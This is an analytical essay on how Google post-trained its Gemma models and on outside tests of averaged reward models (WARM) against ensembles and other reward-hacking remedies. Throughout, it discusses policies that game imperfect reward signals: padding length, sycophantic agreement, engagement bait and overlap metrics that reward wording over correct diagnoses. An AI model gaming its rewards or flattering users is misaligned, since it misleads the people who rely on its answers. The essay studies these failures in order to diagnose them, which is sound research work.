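Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google changed almost everything that could affect these results. Gemma 3 27B learned from a teacher during pre-training, which Gemma 2 27B did not. Google also added images and more languages to the pre-training data. In post-training, it introduced verifiable rewards and averaged reward models, and revised the distillation and reinforcement learning methods. The teacher may have been stronger too.

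The pattern of gains is only weak evidence of what caused them. Mathematics improved most, which could be because the verifiable rewards worked or because the student learned, through distillation, how a teacher much better at mathematics solves problems.

*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much distillation can do alone. The researchers adapted pre-trained Gemma 3 models to a different architecture, in which an encoder processes the prompt and a decoder generates the response. They then distilled from a stronger teacher, without reinforcement learning and with much less compute than Gemma 3's post-training.

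Their largest model scored 30.5 on HumanEval before post-training and 76.8 afterwards. In their tests, Gemma 3 4B went from 36.0 to 70.7 with the full Gemma 3 recipe. A large gain on short programs therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning or averaged reward models. But Gemma 3 4B scored higher on HiddenMath, 35.1 to 28.8, so reinforcement learning may have helped more there. The comparison is rough because the adapted model has about twice as many parameters in its language networks and received about 2 trillion extra tokens of pre-training.

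Averaged reward models should matter most for open-ended conversation, where a program can't check the answer. The Arena rating is the closest available measure, but it also reflects the teacher, the training data and the model's general ability. To isolate the effect of averaging, Google would have to run the same reinforcement learning with one reward model and with an average of several, then ask people to compare the answers. Its published ablations for Gemma 3 don't include this comparison; they cover architecture, vision and distillation in pre-training.

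### Gemma 4: a similar recipe with fewer details

Google published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July 2026. The family includes four dense models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The team describes the post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paragraph on filtering the post-training data is almost identical to the one for Gemma 3.

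The Gemma 4 report doesn't mention WARM, WARP or BOND in its text or reference list. Google no longer discloses whether it used a teacher in post-training, which rewards it used, or whether it averaged any reward models or policies. The report's account of post-training doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but Google clearly used it. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a faster model derived from Gemma 4, whose developers adapted the data from "the Gemma 4 RL recipe".

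The word "similar" suggests that Google kept at least some of the earlier methods. So does the presence of Ramé, Ferret, Vieillard and Sessa among Gemma 4's core contributors. But neither shows that Google averaged reward models again.

One reason for Google to change the recipe for thinking is that WARP's KL penalty worked poorly on long chains of reasoning in Zhang and Ba's experiments. Google also has to decide whether to reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. A checker that looks only at the final answer doesn't directly reward correct or readable reasoning. A learned reward model could judge the reasoning too, but the policy could then learn to write reasoning that merely looks convincing. Google hasn't said which approach it took.

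The results improved greatly.

| Evaluation | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 20.8 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| IFEval | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| Arena rating, 19 June 2026 | 1366 | 1451 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for American high school students. The 2026 problems are a good test in one respect, because Gemma 4's pre-training data ends in January 2025 and can't contain them.

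But the two models were tested under different conditions. The Gemma 4 model card labels the Gemma 3 results "no think", while Gemma 4 had its thinking mode switched on and could therefore use many more tokens on each problem. Part of the gain may come from better training and part from the extra computation. Google would need to report Gemma 4's AIME score with thinking switched off to separate the two.

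Thinking doesn't explain every improvement. Google ran its long-context tests without it, and the score on RULER at 128,000 tokens still rose from 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B to 96.4 for Gemma 4 31B. Google also changed how the model handles long inputs, which may explain some of that gain. As with Gemma 3, the architecture, pre-training and post-training all changed at once, and the teacher may have changed too.

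The 85-point Arena gap means people would prefer Gemma 4 to Gemma 3 27B about 62% of the time. Arena ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable. Gemma 3 27B's rating rose from 1338 in March 2025 to 1366 in June 2026, although the model hadn't changed. Comparing Gemma 4's rating with the older figure would exaggerate the improvement by 28 points.

### Models built on Gemma

Reports on models derived from Gemma fill in a few details, but the averaging and ensembles they describe differ from WARM.

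The clearest use of weight averaging is in *T5Gemma 2*. Zhang and colleagues made each final pre-trained model by averaging the last five checkpoints from its training run, saved 10,000 steps apart. The checkpoints are neither reward models nor policies from reinforcement learning. They also come from a single run, and averaging within a single run was less useful in the WARM and WARP experiments.

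Google's translation researchers used several reward models without averaging their weights. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on translations and then ran reinforcement learning with what they call "an ensemble of reward models". It has five members:

- MetricX, a trained network that scores the quality of a translation
- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 27B trained to mark individual errors
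- ChrF, a formula that measures overlap with a reference translation
- a prompted language model that marks phrases a native speaker wouldn't write
- a general reward model adapted from Gemma 3's post-training

The researchers add the signals together during training. Some apply to a whole translation, while others reward or penalise particular words. The members of this ensemble measure different qualities, whereas those of the prediction ensembles in the WARM experiments all estimated the same thing from the same data. One member can therefore catch an error that another misses. For example, a fluent translation that changes the meaning might score well with the fourth judge but poorly with MetricX. The fifth member may itself be a weight average, since it comes from Gemma 3's setup, but the researchers don't say so.

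TranslateGemma's results show why it matters to evaluate a model with a metric that played no part in its training. Google used MetricX to help select the best of 128 Gemini translations for the fine-tuning data, as part of the reward, and as one of the metrics for evaluating the finished models. TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 on MetricX in all 55 language pairs. The average score on COMET, which Google did not use as a reward, also rose, from 83.1 to 84.4 for the 27B model.

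Professional translators then compared the 27B models in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma made fewer or less serious errors in seven pairs, there was almost no difference in two, and it made more errors in Japanese to English, where it often got names wrong. English to German showed almost no difference, although its MetricX error score had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. A better score on the training metric therefore didn't always mean a translation that people considered better. This isn't proof of reward hacking, because the human and automatic evaluations used different texts.

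The medical models stay closer to Gemma 3. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes the same distillation and reinforcement learning recipes with medical data added. MedGemma's developers found that reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT for medical images, so they used it for all post-training with images. For MedGemma 1.5, Google added teachers that specialised in CT scans, MRI scans and pathology slides. Google doesn't mention weight averaging in its account of the training, though the model may have inherited some through Gemma 3's recipes.

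MedGemma 1.5's reward for the pathology slides was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the response in the same order. It takes little compute but doesn't measure whether a diagnosis is right. If the reference is "no evidence of malignancy" and the model writes "evidence of malignancy", the response scores 0.86 out of 1 under the standard formula, despite meaning the opposite.

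The 4B model's ROUGE-L score for pathology slides rose from 2.2 out of 100 in the first MedGemma to 49.4 in version 1.5. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 12.2. Some of that difference is probably medical skill, but some may come from learning the reports' usual wording. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* uses ROUGE-L for both training and evaluation on this task, so the score can't separate the two.

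DiffusionGemma generates blocks of 256 tokens at once rather than one token at a time. Its developers fine-tuned a finished Gemma 4 model to generate text this way, then combined reinforcement learning with training to use fewer steps per block. This second stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by about 10 points and made responses shorter. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that reinforcement learning often makes ordinary language models write longer reasoning, and it attributes the shorter responses to the combined training objective. They therefore don't show that Gemma 4's own rewards were free of a bias towards length.

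## Tests by others: averaged reward models and the released Gemma models

Most of the evidence for WARM comes from the Google DeepMind researchers who developed it. Other groups have since used it as a baseline for their own methods. In their tests, averaging usually improved on a single reward model, but some newer methods did better.

### Six averaged reward models on Llama 3

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, averaged six reward models and used the averaged model to train Meta's Llama 3 8B. They first ran SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, then trained the policy with PPO on prompts from the same data. For a separate summarisation task, they used Reddit posts at every stage.

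The researchers were mainly testing their own method, EPPO, which changes the reinforcement learning but not the reward model. They define energy loss as the total size of the numbers entering a layer of the network minus the total size of those leaving it. In the final layer, this loss grew during training, most of all for hacked responses. EPPO therefore lowers the reward when a response's energy loss differs from the SFT model's.

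They compared EPPO with WARM and with three prediction ensembles of five reward models. They also compared it with two methods that change how a single reward model is trained. ODIN gives the reward model two output heads, trains one to capture the preference for length, and discards that head before reinforcement learning. InfoRM compresses each response into a small internal representation, which is trained to keep only the information that predicts the preference label.

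GPT-4 compared each rival's responses with EPPO's, judging every pair in both orders. The table gives each rival's score, counting ties as half a win, so a score of 50 would mean it matched EPPO.

| Reward used in training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (general requests) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 15.5 | 16 | 22 | 23.5 |
| One reward model and a KL penalty | 26 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
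| WARM, six models | 27.5 | 29 | 33 | 40 |
| Ensemble, average score | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33.5 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
| Ensemble, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 25.5 | 24 | 36 | 42 |
| ODIN | 25 | 39 | 30 | 45.5 |
| InfoRM | 40.5 | 36 | 43 | 43.5 |

WARM clearly beat a single reward model in all four tests. It also beat the ordinary ensemble in all four, though it used one more model than the ensemble did. The two cautious ensembles and ODIN each beat WARM twice and lost to it twice. InfoRM scored higher than WARM in all four tests.

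These rankings are indirect because each rival was compared only with EPPO. A policy can do relatively well against one opponent and badly against another, so small differences mean little.

The win rates also measure general quality, not reward hacking. To identify hacking in conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a response strayed from the question, refused a harmless request or kept repeating itself. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 200 examples. To save money, the researchers didn't use this check on WARM or the ensembles. Instead, they looked for responses that were far from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's internal representation. WARM and the ensembles produced fewer of these outliers than a single reward model did, but some remained. The researchers plotted these results without giving counts, so readers can't tell which method reduced hacking most.

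### How closely the test followed WARM

Miao and colleagues chose six models because WARM's developers, Ramé and colleagues, recommended that number. But WARM also relies on differences between the models. Its developers varied the learning rate, the dropout and the starting point, then picked the best six of ten. The energy-loss paper gives one learning rate for its reward models, 0.000001, and one pass through the data, and doesn't mention varying anything between the six runs.

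If the runs differed only in the order of the data, they probably produced similar models, which left fewer differences for averaging to cancel. The models can't have been nearly identical, though, or WARM would hardly have improved on a single model. The experiment may therefore understate how much averaging a more varied set of models could help.

The tuning was uneven too. The researchers tried eight penalty strengths for EPPO on each task and picked the best. They tried five for the KL penalty and describe no similar search for WARM.

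They also seem to have trained the WARM policy without a KL penalty, which they treat as a separate remedy. This is a bigger departure from Ramé and colleagues, who kept the penalty in their experiments and found only that WARM worked best with a weaker one. In the table, a single reward model with a KL penalty beats WARM on harmlessness by 8.5 points. The paper doesn't test WARM with a KL penalty, which is the obvious next experiment.

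The researchers checked some of GPT-4's verdicts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two human experts, who broadly agreed. Those checks covered the KL and length penalties but not WARM.

### A larger comparison with a different ranking

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with four policies in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which shares a lead author and several others with the earlier paper. They were testing an extended version of InfoRM, so they compared each rival with a policy trained on InfoRM's reward. They used the same SFT and preference data but replaced the Reddit task with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts.

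The next table averages each rival's score over the four sets of prompts. Ties again count as half, and a score of 50 would mean the rival matched InfoRM.

| Reward used in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 25 | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| One reward model and a KL penalty | 37 | 39 | 35 | 42 |
| WARM | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Ensemble, average score | 32 | 34 | 40 | 39 |
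| Ensemble, lowest score | 36 | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Ensemble, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 34 | 33 | 35 | 35 |

WARM beat a single reward model in 13 of the 16 combinations of policy and test. All three exceptions involved a Llama policy and either the helpfulness or the AlpacaFarm prompts. But WARM scored below every ensemble in all 16 combinations.

This contradicts the energy-loss paper. Both papers tested Llama 3 8B on helpfulness, harmlessness and AlpacaFarm prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. WARM did better than the ordinary ensemble on all three sets in the energy-loss paper but worse on all three in the other. Part of the reversal might come from the different opponents, from different training settings or from variation between runs. These experiments don't settle whether averaging weights gives a better reward than averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues had found a clear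 advantage for WARM, but against an ensemble of only two models.

A single reward model with the KL penalty again did well, outscoring WARM on average for every policy, with by far its largest leads on the safety prompts. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 51 on harmlessness against WARM's 27, but only 24.5 on helpfulness against WARM's 36.5. The penalty evidently stopped the policy from learning some harmful habit that it learned with WARM, perhaps excessive refusals, but the policy also improved less in helpfulness. J-BOND and WARP each include a penalty for moving away from an anchor, so Google can combine such a penalty with WARM, and these results for WARM alone may not predict how well it worked in Gemma 3.

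InfoRM consistently beats WARM in both papers, although its own developers ran the tests. A plausible reason is that WARM can weaken a misleading feature only if some of the runs failed to learn it, whereas InfoRM is designed to stop each reward model from learning such features. But InfoRM has a similar weakness. If labellers usually preferred longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the compression objective favours keeping it.

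### Errors that all the models share

Shared errors also limit prediction ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members often made similar mistakes.

Even an ensemble that always takes its members' lowest score can fail in this way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that such an ensemble protects the policy only if at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. Suppose each of five reward models has a 20% chance of overrating a particular response. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate it only about 0.03% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single model.

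This limit should apply at least as strongly to averaged weights. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models with separate pre-training runs than from models that differed only in fine-tuning. WARM can't get this benefit because its models must share their pre-training.

Experiments on text generation also suggest that merged models and ensembles behave alike. *Merge and Guide* (2025) steered a language model as it generated text, using value models, which estimate the eventual reward of a partly written response. It compared merging the value models' weights with combining their predictions in an ensemble. The results were close for most pairs of goals, with either method sometimes slightly ahead. No policy was trained against the merged model, so this didn't test reward hacking. But if a merged model's scores are close to an ensemble's, it will probably make most of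 the same mistakes.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM more directly in *Alignment Tampering*. They found that when the preference data favoured a bias, WARM didn't remove it, and the policy learned the bias fully. With InfoRM and a third robust reward model, the policies learned the bias more slowly but also improved less.

WARM loses the warning sign that disagreement within an ensemble can provide. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this warning sign in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained five reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the models' scores varied on ordinary chat, mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The scores varied about as much on ordinary chat as on the other four kinds of text, which were unlike the training data. The disagreement also did not track the noise when the researchers deliberately reversed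 some of the training labels.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can evidently agree on text that none of them scores reliably. WARM may therefore lose less information by merging the models than the theory suggests.

Sun and colleagues propose a single reward model, PURM, that outputs both a score and a range of uncertainty around it. PURM lowers the reward when a response's range overlaps heavily with those of many other responses, since the overlap is taken as a sign that the score is unreliable. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PURM was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the average of five. WARM would have been a natural comparison because it also requires only one network, but the researchers didn't include it.

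### What the released checkpoints can reveal

None of these experiments used Google's reward models, which Google hasn't released. Outsiders can study only the pre-trained and finished Gemma models.

Comparing the two shows whether a habit appeared during post-training. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) does this for responses that resemble emotional distress, such as despairing or self-critical remarks after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. The pre-trained Gemma model was about as likely to write them as pre-trained models from other families. Post-training made them more common in Gemma but less common in the other families. (The comparison concerns what the models write, and doesn't require them to feel anything.)

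Post-training is therefore the likely source, but it includes both distillation and reinforcement learning. The reward models might have favoured emotional language, or at least failed to penalise it. Gemma might also have learned it from its teacher, which is probably one of Google's Gemini models, where the researchers found similar responses. The study can't separate these explanations or show whether averaging reward models made the tendency stronger or weaker.

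Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is equally hard to trace. Labellers may prefer to hear that they are right, which would train a reward model to favour agreement. But a teacher can also pass sycophancy on through its responses. Long answers could also come from either source. The pre-trained model is a poor baseline for both tendencies, because it doesn't reliably answer as an assistant.

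A better comparison would start from the model as it was just before reinforcement learning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) makes this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the same prompts to the SFT model and to the policies trained from it, then measured how four habits had changed. Policies that reasoned before answering used fewer bullet lists than those that didn't, and they didn't necessarily exploit length more. But they became more likely to write engagement bait, text meant to keep the user talking. Because the comparison began after SFT, the researchers could attribute these changes to reinforcement learning.

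For Gemma, the equivalent would be the model after distillation but before reinforcement learning, which Google doesn't publish. Even with that checkpoint, the comparison would show only the combined effect of the rewards, the training algorithm and the merging of policies.

### How much Chatbot Arena can show

Chatbot Arena may avoid some of these problems because its raters had no part in training Gemma, but they aren't a fully independent check. Like the labellers who train a reward model, they choose between two responses, often without checking the facts. If both groups like long, confident and neatly formatted answers, a policy that exploits this preference will get a higher reward and a higher Arena rating.

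In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the Arena's operators added length and formatting to the statistical model behind the ratings. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features they tested, and correcting for style changed some models' ranks. The correction can't separate padding from useful detail, since a longer answer may also be better.

Developers can also fit a model to the Arena more directly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that a few large companies tested several private versions of a model on the site and could choose which one to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They estimate that Google's models received about 19% of all Arena data, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

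Picking the highest-rated of several private versions can inflate a rating through luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each rating is typically 8 points. The highest-rated version will appear about 12 points better than it is, which matches the lead Google reported for Gemma 2 27B over Llama 3 70B.

More votes after release would gradually correct a score raised by this kind of luck, but not the score of a model that had learned what voters like. Singh and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding Arena data to a model's training mix. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from the Arena, more than doubled.

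The Arena's operators dispute much of the paper. They replied that they publish a rating only for the version a company releases, and that several of the paper's figures are wrong. They also objected that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the training experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the new model. The last objection is fair, but the result still shows that Arena data helps a model on the kinds of prompts Arena users write.

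Armand Joulin, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on Gemma, replied that Google had sent only one Gemma 3 model to the Arena for testing before release. If so, choosing the luckiest of several versions can't explain Gemma 3's rating. His statement doesn't address the training data. Google had already trained Gemma 2 on the kinds of requests that Arena voters make, using prompts from LMSYS-chat-1M, some of which came from the Arena's own site.

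Gemma 3 27B's reported lead of 118 points over its predecessor is too large to be due to luck. Much of it probably reflects real improvement, since the model also improved in mathematics and programming. But the rating doesn't separate the effect of better answers from that of a style voters like. Experts could test this better by comparing Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 answers of similar length and checking each one for errors.
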